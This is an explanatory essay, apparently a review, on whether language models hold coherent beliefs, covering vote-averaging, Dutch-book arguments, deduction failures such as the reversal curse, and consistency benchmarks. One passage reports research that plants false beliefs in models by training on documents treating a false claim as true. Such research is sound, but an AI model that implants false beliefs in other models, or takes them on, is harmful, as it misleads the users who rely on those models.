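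A model that reported these averages as its degrees of belief would therefore not contradict itself. The contradiction appears when 2/3 becomes "yes" and 1/3 becomes "no". People usually want a yes or a no, and a program that produces text has to choose some words. If it always chooses the more popular answer, it will give the same inconsistent trio every time. If it answers each question at random in proportion to the votes, the three answers will be inconsistent 13 times in 27, or about 48 per cent of the time. (This takes "if P then W" as textbook logic does, so that it is false only when P is true and W is false.)

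The distinction affects how to interpret the figure of one in five. Betz and Richardson counted a violation whenever the two lowest degrees of belief in a trio added up to more than 1, a rule they took from fuzzy logic, which allows claims to be partly true. In one of their examples, degrees of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 count as a violation because 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. But ten authors with consistent views could together produce these degrees if five rejected only the first claim, three only the second and two only the third. Degrees of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9 would also count as a violation, even though rounding them gives the consistent answers "no", "yes" and "yes". One in five is therefore an upper limit on how often these models accepted all three claims in a trio.

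Averaging can still produce incoherent numbers if authors don't judge every claim, and real authors never do. A zoologist may often write about fish pain and never mention sport fishing. Suppose 90 per cent of the people who write about P accept it, 90 per cent of those who write about P→W accept that, and only 10 per cent of those who write about W accept it. If P and P→W each had a probability of 0.9, the chance that at least one of them was false would be at most 0.2, so W would need a probability of at least 0.8. Every writer may be consistent, but no probability assignment fits all three figures, so a model that matched them would be incoherent even before any rounding.

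Authors also leave many consequences unstated. Someone who writes that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cat may never compare Ann with Cat. The vote ratio then counts that author as 1 for each of the two stated comparisons and 0.5 for the third, although anyone certain of the first two should also be certain that Ann is taller than Cat. In the simulations, other things being equal, models were less consistent when their training text left more for readers to infer.

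Betz and Richardson tested more of the laws of probability in their 2023 experiments on degrees of belief. The pretrained models' degrees of belief in a comparison and its negation added up to 1, but this was almost automatic because the two are the only sensible ways to fill the same gap in a sentence. The models did much worse on two other laws. Their degrees of belief changed with the order of the premises in the prompt and did not obey the multiplication rule, which governs the probability that two claims are both true. So even in this simple setting, pretraining did not produce an exact average of consistent authors.

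### Predicting one author at a time

Averaging is the best way to predict text only when nothing in the prompt indicates who is writing. If a passage begins in author A's style, a good model will predict A's answers, which are "yes" to all three questions about fish. If it begins in C's style, the model will predict "no", "yes" and "no". Each set of answers is consistent. The simulated authors had no distinctive styles, and Betz and Richardson asked about each comparison on its own, so their models had little except the average on which to base their answers.

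Identifying the author only moves the conflict from within a single conversation to between conversations. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves a simple theorem about this. Suppose that half of the training text comes from an author who asserts that fish feel pain and half from one who denies it. The first usually writes in the style of a campaign leaflet and the second in the style of an angling magazine. Each uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well style reveals the author. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor gives "fish feel pain" a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in the leaflet style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the magazine style.

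If ρ is 0.6, the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Someone could buy a bet from the model at the lower price, sell it the same bet at the higher one, and profit by 0.6 whether or not fish feel pain. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book, and philosophers have long treated vulnerability to one as a sign of incoherent degrees of belief. More training text of the same kind would not help, because the predictor in the theorem is already perfect.

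One objection is that the model has done nothing irrational, because style is evidence about who wrote a passage and a predictor that ignored it would predict worse. Dragonevskiy accepts this but points out that a user's choice of style is not evidence about fish. During pretraining, the model learns to predict what a writer would say next, which depends on the writer's style. Someone who asks an assistant about fish wants to know about fish, and the pretraining objective never compares the answers to the same question in two styles. This seems right, and it means the fault lies in using a text predictor as an adviser rather than in the prediction.

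The effect also appears in practice, at least in small models. Dragonevskiy found that in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, degrees of belief were close to coherent when the question format stayed the same. But bets that exploited changes of format or the difference between a claim and its negation could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

People mostly use models that have gone through post-training, after which the share of authors who hold an opinion no longer determines the answer, because raters can reward a minority view or a reply saying that experts disagree. If post-training also gives the model one stable persona, that persona can act as a single author whose opinions the model predicts in every style. But this works only to the extent that the persona has consistent opinions on the subject. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) observe in *Dutch Books for Language Models*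 that rewarding one example at a time does not necessarily encourage a model to reason across related questions. A rater who approves of an answer about fish pain on Monday and one about fishing on Tuesday may never notice that they conflict. Further training can reduce the inconsistency, though. Betz and Richardson's models became much more consistent when they trained further on texts they had generated themselves.

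### Goldstein's argument that incoherence is unavoidable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that no amount of training text or computing power will make a next-word predictor coherent. The argument concerns answers given in separate conversations, and it makes three assumptions.

1. The model gives each possible answer a probability and then either produces the most probable one or draws one at random according to the probabilities.
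2. These probabilities respect the meaning of the questions. For example, "yes" to "Is A true?" is exactly as probable as "no" to "Is A not true?". Goldstein calls this semantic coherence.
3. The model is uncertain about what to say, including when the question asks for a probability.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A (the red party wins an election) and 0.4 for B (the blue party wins it). Since A and B cannot both happen, semantic coherence requires 0.8 for "A or B". A model that always produces the most probable answer will then say that red won't win, that blue won't win, and that one of them will. The contradiction again comes from rounding each probability to a yes or no. Goldstein grants that answering this way may not be irrational, since some philosophers think people may assert whichever answer they consider most likely, and anyone who does so will sometimes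 make inconsistent guesses.

Goldstein argues that asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has to choose which number to state, even though it no longer has to round to yes or no. For example, its expectations about the answer might match three forecasters in the training text, each of them coherent.

| Forecaster | Probability that the model answers like this forecaster | A | B | A or B |
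|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

When a user asks about A, the most probable answer is the first forecaster's 30%. For B, it is the first forecaster's 40%. But the second and third forecasters both give 30% for "A or B", so that answer has a combined probability of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the first forecaster's answer. The model therefore states 30%, 40% and 30%, when the last figure should be 70%, the sum of the other two.

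A model that bets at these prices will lose $40 whoever wins. It pays $30 for a bet that returns $100 if red wins and $40 for the same bet on blue, and it sells a $100 bet on "red or blue" for $30. If either party wins, the model collects $100 and pays it to the buyer of the third bet. If neither wins, nobody collects anything.

The contradiction comes from stating the most popular number for each question separately. A person unsure which forecaster to trust could avoid it by averaging. Weighting the forecasters by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up correctly. This is the same kind of average that made the vote ratios coherent.

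Goldstein extends the argument to preferences. Suppose the model has a probability of 0.4 of answering like someone who ranks three actions X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 0.2 each for the orders Y, Z, X; Z, X, Y; and Z, Y, X. It will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could charge it a small fee for each exchange and bring it back to where it started, a trick known as a money pump. Choosing answers at random makes the inconsistency worse, because the model can then follow one ranking for one question and another for the next.

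The argument shows that a next-word predictor *can* be incoherent in this way, but Goldstein's claim that this is "guaranteed" depends heavily on the third assumption. If one forecaster had a probability above 0.5, a model that chose the most probable answer would follow that forecaster on every question and be coherent. Goldstein acknowledges this condition but expects models to be uncertain enough to meet it, because text about probabilities is as varied as text about anything else and because training methods penalise extreme predictions.

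That defence applies much better to pretraining than to post-training. Goldstein treats post-training as irrelevant to the argument, but a model that developers reward for accurate forecasts no longer has to match the variety of human answers. It could work out the average of 21% internally and then give that number almost every time. Goldstein thinks this would go against the spirit of next-word prediction, but post-training is largely an attempt to depart from that spirit.

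He also discusses giving up semantic coherence. A model that was going to deny both A and B could be certain that the answer to "A or B" is "no", whatever its probabilities for A and B would imply. Its answers would then be consistent, but it would predict text less well, because people who accept A also tend to accept "A or B". Real models often fail to treat equivalent sentences alike, but this does not make them consistent. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) contains a separate argument that this failure leaves language models open to Dutch books, and a test in which ChatGPT failed to recognise that short sentences were equivalent and accepted losing bets on them.

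One could also reply that the model has coherent degrees of belief internally and only its answers are incoherent. The token probabilities in the first step of the election example are coherent. Goldstein responds that internal numbers count as beliefs only if they combine with desires to produce sensible action, and that a next-word predictor picks words by how probable they are, not by how good their results would be. Whether that rules out beliefs depends on how coherent a believer's behaviour must be, and he notes that human preferences can be inconsistent too.

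Goldstein's biggest concession is that nothing in principle prevents a model from being coherent within a single conversation. If the model has already said 30% for A and 40% for B, those answers are part of the text it is continuing, and a model that has learned the rules of probability can calculate that the next answer must be 70%. His argument applies when people ask a model related questions in separate sessions, as researchers who test its forecasts often do.

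Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked each model 14 such questions about each stock, each in a separate session, and calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined range a probability of 0.8167. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

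Incoherence was common, as Goldstein would predict, but his explanation does not fit the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely. They put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and 95 per cent of the answers were the same every time. A model that drew its answers at random with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would give five identical answers only about 1.5 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's answer to each question was nearly fixed, but its answers to different questions were still inconsistent with one another. Its forecasts also became less coherent when the person asking mentioned irrelevant details, such as having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70 per cent.

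When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts fell almost to the level that rounding would cause. The model could make its forecasts agree when it saw the questions together, but did not when it saw them one at a time, which is how Andrews and Sarkar expect most people to ask them.

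## Can a model work out what follows from what it accepts?

Current models can derive mathematical results that are many steps away from the premises in a prompt, yet models have often missed one-step consequences of facts they learned in training. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts show a similar pattern. Looking at how a person or program works out what follows from a list of claims helps explain the difference.

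### Forward and backward chaining

Forward chaining starts from a list of premises. The reasoner looks for a rule whose conditions are all on the list, adds the rule's conclusion, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. In the fish example, P and P→W give W, so "sport fishing is wrong" goes on the list. N and N→¬P give ¬P, so "fish do not feel pain" goes on it too. No other "if … then" claims remain, so the process stops.

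Backward chaining starts from a question. To find out whether sport fishing is wrong, the reasoner looks for a rule that ends in W and finds P→W. It then checks whether fish feel pain, and since P is on the list, W follows. This search never touched N, and skipping claims in this way saves a lot of work if the list contains a million claims and few concern fishing. But it can leave a contradiction undetected. Someone who asked whether sport fishing is *not* wrong would find ¬W on the list and stop without deriving W.

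Both searches used only one rule of inference, modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". Other rules, such as modus tollens, give further results. Someone who accepts that fishing is wrong if fish feel pain, but is sure that fishing is fine, can use modus tollens as a second way to conclude that fish feel no pain.

A reasoner can't derive everything that follows from its beliefs, because that set, called the deductive closure, is infinite. Even if it only joined claims with "and", 50 beliefs would produce more than a quadrillion combinations, nearly all of them useless. Checking one claim at a time is more manageable, but in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide in every case whether a claim follows from given premises, if the claims can use "all", "some" and relations such as "is taller than". A program can find a proof whenever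 one exists, but if a long search has found nothing, there may be no way to tell whether a longer one would.

Much of the skill in deduction is therefore choosing which consequences to draw. The useful ones usually are relevant to a question someone has asked or conflict with something else the reasoner accepts.

### Deduction from premises in the prompt

Early language models were poor at deduction even when the prompt contained every premise. Cheng and colleagues report that LLaMA-13B scored 33.63 per cent on problems with three possible answers ("true", "false" and "unknown"), where guessing would score 33.33 per cent. Later models do far better but still make mistakes, some of which resemble human ones.

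In one card puzzle, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because John could have the queen and someone else the jack while Sally also has a king. Yet 60 per cent of people in one set of data said that it does follow. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers. Sally's king seems to match one of them, so they drop the other too early.

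In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used this theory to generate 383 problems that should invite such mistakes. They set the problems in imaginary places such as an alchemist's laboratory and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. Models that users rated more highly did not answer correctly more often, but a larger share of their errors were the ones the theory predicts for people (correlation 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced these errors in many models, although the order doesn't affect what follows.

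These results are weak evidence of how often models fail at ordinary deduction, because the study used only problems on which the theory predicts a mistake. The scoring was also lenient in that any logical consequence counted as correct, so a model could pass by repeating a premise. The newest models in the study included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, and the researchers allowed reasoning models only 2,400 tokens of thinking, far less than current models can use.

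### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematical research is a much harder test of deduction, and a computer can check some of the results. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or results it has already verified.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released new results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results.

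The proofs without a Lean version were less reliable. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

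After a proof passes the Lean check, people still have to verify that the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed this for the new results. People also have to check that the proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is sound, because the Lean proof may use a different argument.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct roots. The theorem was true and Lean accepted the new proof, but this did not show that the argument the model was asked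 to translate was correct.

The same researchers found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. For example, one estimate is stronger in the paper than in Lean, because the Lean version needs an extra derivative. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's.

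These mismatches matter fairly little to whether models can deduce, because a valid Lean proof is a long deduction whether or not it matches the accompanying paper. The Lean proofs are therefore strong evidence that a 2026 model can derive distant consequences from premises, given enough computation. Human reviewers have also accepted some machine-made proofs. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom Math, a start-up whose program writes proofs in Lean, says that five leading journals have accepted its proofs in articles written by people.

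The model behind OpenAI's release still failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, and the company says that thousands remain unsolved. It is also unclear how far the model can choose for itself which consequences are worth pursuing. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specialised questions, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

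Mathematics also avoids much of what makes a worldview difficult. Mathematicians agree on most of the axioms and definitions that a proof starts from, so a model can usually take them for granted. Someone thinking about fish has to use premises that may conflict with their other beliefs and that other people reject.

### Premises that the model takes to be false

People tend to judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Language models have a similar weakness. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Bonagiri, 2025) observes that models typically accept a syllogism about humans being mortal but often reject one of the same form with the premise "pigs are birds".

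Bonagiri measured the effect with CounterLogic, a set of problems that covers nine forms of inference and uses nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Half of the arguments are valid, and half of the examples conflict with ordinary knowledge, so a model can't do well just by calling plausible arguments valid. Accuracy was 27 per cent lower on average when the content conflicted with what the models had learned.

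Across several tasks, the gap fell from 27 to 11 per cent and overall accuracy rose by 7.5 per cent when the prompt asked the model to say whether the premises were true before saying whether the conclusion followed. One explanation is that once the model has said that pigs are not birds, its disagreement with the premise interferes less with its judgement of the argument. The thesis dates from May 2025, and more recent reasoning models may have a smaller gap.

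A model needs to work out what follows from its beliefs in order to examine them. Suppose it is confident that fish feel pain, but it also accepts a claim N and accepts that if N is true, fish do not feel pain. To notice the contradiction, it has to see that the last two claims imply that fish do not feel pain, even though it thinks that conclusion is false. If it rejects the inference because the conclusion looks wrong, it will keep all three inconsistent claims.

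Setting learned knowledge aside completely would not work either. Cheng and colleagues discuss an argument with two premises: any person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. A logic program given a literal translation of these premises can't conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because neither premise states that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. Readers supply both facts from memory without noticing. Most everyday reasoning depends on unstated premises like these.

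### Deduction from what is in the weights

If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models could fail to draw even this inference. They trained versions of GPT-3 and Llama on invented facts like this one, each stated in only one order. When they asked about the facts in the other order, the models were no more likely to give the correct name than a random one.

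They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. A likely explanation is that training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after A but not A after B.

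The reversal curse depends on the training text. Models have little difficulty with facts that people often state in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on additional text with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which made them much better at reversed questions. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that models generally reversed facts and completed simple syllogisms more reliably when the facts were in a prompt than when the models had been trained on them. Adding such deductions to the training text narrowed the difference, and developers can also use this method to make a model's beliefs more consistent.

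Combining two stored facts can be harder than reversing one. Someone who knows that Ann's husband is Bob and that Bob was born in Paris can say where Ann's husband was born. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. The models failed when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They could succeed under the same condition when one fact was invented and the other was a real fact from pretraining. So language models can make two-step inferences without writing them out, but having learned both premises does not guarantee that they will.

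Researchers have also changed a single fact in a model and checked whether the model then accepted what follows from it. If a model comes to believe that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also believe that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) tested 5,000 edits and found that methods that alter the model's weights often changed the target fact without changing what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

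Later work had more success by training models on many documents that treat a false claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a claim affected numerical estimates several logical steps away, and whether it survived when the model was challenged. Training on documents often produced beliefs that behaved much like ordinary ones, whereas editing the weights directly did not. However, claims that contradicted basic world knowledge remained fragile.

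It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from deduction. Varied documents about a false claim may state some of its consequences, so the model could learn those directly instead of deducing them. Training can also change a model's claims about subjects with no logical connection to the training data, as when training on archaic bird names changed models' claims about the United States.

### What one pass can compute

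A language model calculates the probabilities for each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many operations it can perform in sequence in each pass, and the limit is the same whether a question takes two steps of deduction or two hundred.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* how this design limits transformers, the type of network that most current language models use. If the precision of the network's numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is.

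Forward chaining, which works out whether a claim follows from a list of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C", is probably too hard for circuits of fixed depth. The problem is P-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). If one pass of the model could always solve it, circuits of fixed depth could solve every such problem, which most theorists doubt.

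Writing out the steps removes this limit. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Once a model has written "sport fishing is wrong", it can use that claim as a premise in later passes, as forward chaining requires. The gain is slight if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

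These theorems describe what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. They also don't explain why models fail at two-step questions, since modern networks have far more than two layers. *Hopping Too Late*, by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), suggests an explanation. To find where Ann's husband was born, the network has to identify the husband and then look up his birthplace. If it identifies him only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could have supplied the birthplace.

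They tested this by copying the network's activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the calculation continue. In up to 66 per cent of the cases a model got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Writing down the husband's name has much the same effect, because the next pass starts from the first layer with the name in its input.

### Missing ability or unused ability?

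Reversed facts are the clearest case where a model can't work out what follows from what it accepts, since even a long chain of thought may not help. A model that has read only "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" may struggle to say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. It could answer easily if it recalled the sentence, but it learned to produce the title from the composer's name, and the question gives only the title. It could guess composers and check each one, but it would be unlikely to guess an obscure name.

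Two-step questions are different because models can often answer them once they can write out the steps. In CounterLogic, asking models first whether the premises were true removed more than half of the gap without further training. At least that part of the gap therefore came from models not using a logical ability they already had.

When a model is asked about its own worldview, the main difficulty may be recalling the right premises. Backward chaining searches a list of beliefs, and a language model has no such list. When a user asks whether sport fishing is wrong, a model with room to reason could first consider whether fish feel pain, then whether that would make fishing wrong, and combine the answers. It could also repeat a familiar defence of fishing that never mentions pain. The deduction takes one step, but the question contains no cue to consider whether fish feel pain.

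Researchers could measure how much each difficulty contributes. They could ask a model about P, P→W and W in three separate conversations and find the cases where it accepts P and P→W but rejects W. They could then ask about W again after telling the model to list its relevant beliefs. If it now lists both premises and accepts W, it was able to reach W but had not done so when asked about W alone. If it leaves out P, it has failed to recall it. If it lists both premises and still rejects W without withdrawing either, it has failed at the deduction itself. The strongest models should rarely fail in this last way, given what they can now prove in mathematics.

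## How often do models contradict themselves, and can they notice it?

The simplest way to look for contradictions is to compare a model's answers two at a time. This would catch Llama 2 saying both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not, but would miss any contradiction that appears only when three or more claims are combined.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Any two of these three fish claims can be true together, but all three cannot: fish feel pain (P), sport fishing is wrong if fish feel pain (P→W), and sport fishing is not wrong (¬W). P and P→W are both true if fish feel pain and sport fishing is wrong. P and ¬W are both true if fish feel pain and sport fishing is not wrong. P→W and ¬W are both true if fish feel no pain and sport fishing is not wrong.

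Checking every group of three would catch this contradiction but miss larger ones. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a construction that shows why no group size is large enough. It works like a puzzle in which ten people sit in a circle and each votes for one of two parties. For each pair of neighbours there is a claim, either that they vote the same way or that they vote differently. Going round the circle has to lead back to the first person's party, so the claims can all be true only if an even number of them are "differently". Nine "same" claims and one "differently" claim are therefore inconsistent, but any nine of the ten can all be true, so checking every group of nine would not reveal the contradiction.

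Cutting a long list in half and checking each half doesn't work either, because the conflict may need claims from both halves.

Showing that a set of claims is consistent means finding a situation in which they are all true. If the claims use only "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", a situation is just a choice of true or false for each basic statement, and looking for one that makes every claim true is called the satisfiability problem. The three claims above contain two basic statements, P and W, so there are four possible situations. The full list of five fish claims also contains N, which makes eight, because each extra basic statement doubles the number.

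You can easily check whether a set of claims is true in a proposed situation by going through them one at a time. Showing that no situation makes them all true can take an enormous search, and most computer scientists think no method could be fast in every case. Programs called SAT solvers still handle many large problems quickly, because a few claims often rule out most situations early on.

A worldview is harder to check than this. Many of its claims use "all" or "some", and Church and Turing showed that no program can decide in every case whether such claims are consistent. Ordinary sentences must also be translated into logic first, and people may disagree about the translation. Researchers therefore write small groups of questions whose logical relations they already know, instead of trying to check everything a model would say. They then measure set-level consistency, the share of groups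 in which the model's answers pass when judged together. The definition of passing varies between tests and has a large effect on the results.

### One question in five forms

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, introduce CRTBench, a set of 350 families of five questions each. In one family, the premises are "if it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "it is raining", and the first question is whether the ground is wet. The second version replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The third question is whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet, and the fourth is whether the ground is not wet, which reverses the right answer. The fifth version puts the question in the passive voice. The model must reply "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined", and it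 passes a family only if all five answers are correct.

In runs from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the first questions correctly but passed only 60.3 per cent of the families. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed between 86 and 90 per cent. OpenAI's older o4-mini, which was trained to reason step by step before answering, passed the most, at 96.9 per cent.

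The 98.9 per cent figure covers only the plainest wording of each question. GPT-5.4-mini did almost as well with the passive voice (98.7 per cent) but much worse with double negation (84.6 per cent) and contrapositives (72.4 per cent). It struggled with negation rather than with rewording in general. Multiplying its success rates on the four most common reformulations gives about 57 per cent, close to the 60.3 per cent it achieved on whole families. The low family score is therefore roughly what we would expect if errors on different reformulations were independent.

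Since passing requires correct answers, a model could fail a family without contradicting itself by getting all five versions wrong. This can explain very few of GPT-5.4-mini's 139 failures. It got the first question wrong in only about four of those families, so in at least 135 it answered the first question correctly and a reformulation incorrectly. Some of these failures may be due more to ambiguous English than to faulty logic. If someone asks "Is the ground not wet?", the reply "no" can mean either that the negative statement is false or that the ground is not wet, and the scoring allows only the first reading.

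OpenAI lets users set how much GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini reason before they answer. Moving this setting from "none" to "high" raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3 to 85.4 per cent of families. Telling it to think step by step without changing the setting raised its score by 1.4 points, which could be chance. GPT-5.4's score stayed at 86.6 per cent because large gains in some categories together offset an even larger loss in another.

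| Category (50 families each) | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Several-step inference | 100% | 100% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |

Every wrong answer behind the fall from 92 to 20 per cent was "cannot be determined". GPT-5.4 gave that reply to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and to 119 with it, and Gu and Chen's answer key counts all of these replies as mistakes. They suggest that more reasoning made the model too cautious, but it may instead have applied a stricter logic than the key does. In most modern textbooks, "all unicorns have horns" does not imply "some unicorn has a horn", because there may be no unicorns. If the questions depend on inferences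 of this kind, "cannot be determined" is a defensible answer to some of them.

The quantifier result also depends heavily on the pass rule. A model that answers "yes" to one version and "cannot be determined" to an equivalent one has given different answers about the same inference, but it has not made conflicting claims. If "cannot be determined" counted as making no claim, GPT-5.4 would have passed all 50 quantifier families at both settings.

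### Scattered errors

Models were much less consistent on a second benchmark. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, which appeared on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR, introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 logically connected sets. A set might contain questions about a conditional and its contrapositive, or about the steps in a chain of reasoning and the conclusion that follows from them. The paper tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best of them, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0 per cent of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7 per cent of the sets. Every model's consistency score was 36 to 57 percentage points below its accuracy.

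A gap of this size doesn't need any special tendency to contradict oneself. The sets contain about 3.9 questions on average. If a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.83, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting a whole set right is

0.83^3.86 ≈ 0.49,

or 49 per cent, very close to the 46.7 per cent that GPT-4.1 achieved. Anyone who is right five times in six will often make at least one mistake in four attempts.

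This calculation assumes that a set passes only when every answer is correct, but the abstract does not define the rule. If the answers only had to be consistent with one another, some sets with wrong answers would pass too, because wrong answers can be mutually consistent. Independent errors would then produce a pass rate of at least 49 per cent, and GPT-4.1 would have done slightly worse than that.

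The result isn't reassuring on either reading, because a model with a settled worldview shouldn't make independent errors. If it held a mistaken view on some subject, it would get most of the related questions wrong, and the remaining sets would be entirely right. GPT-4.1 made about 324 errors. If these had fallen in as few sets as possible, about 83 per cent of the sets would have been fully correct. If they had been spread over as many sets as possible, the figure would have been 34 per cent. The actual figure was 46.7 per cent, assuming that passing a set means getting every question right. This is much nearer the bottom of the range, which suggests that the model mostly answered related questions as if they were unrelated.

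*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* also proposes a remedy, Consistency-Guided Decoding, that needs no further training. It checks a model's answers for conflicts and repairs those that conflict. The check uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Across 17 models, the method raised set-level consistency by an average of 6.6 points and accuracy by an average of 2.8 points. GPT-4o's consistency rose the most, by 19.7 points.

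Much of the average gain in consistency could be a by-product of the gain in accuracy. If errors are independent, raising accuracy from 83.0 to 85.8 per cent would by itself raise the share of fully correct sets by almost 7 percentage points. For a model that starts at 70 per cent accuracy, the same improvement would add about 4 points. Removing conflicts is still useful, because it made the answers more accurate using only the relations between them, without an answer key. But if the checker compares answers only in pairs, it can't detect a contradiction like the one in the fish triple.

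### Tests that allow wrong answers

A model can be wrong without contradicting itself, so a test for contradiction should compare the model's answers with each other rather than with the facts. *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) defines such a test for claims built with "not", "and" and "or". For example, a model should answer "yes" to "p and q" exactly when it answers "yes" to both p and q. Llama 2 7B broke this rule when it accepted the claim that artistic gymnastics is played in Brazil and was a sport at the 2012 Olympics, but rejected the claim that it is played in Brazil.

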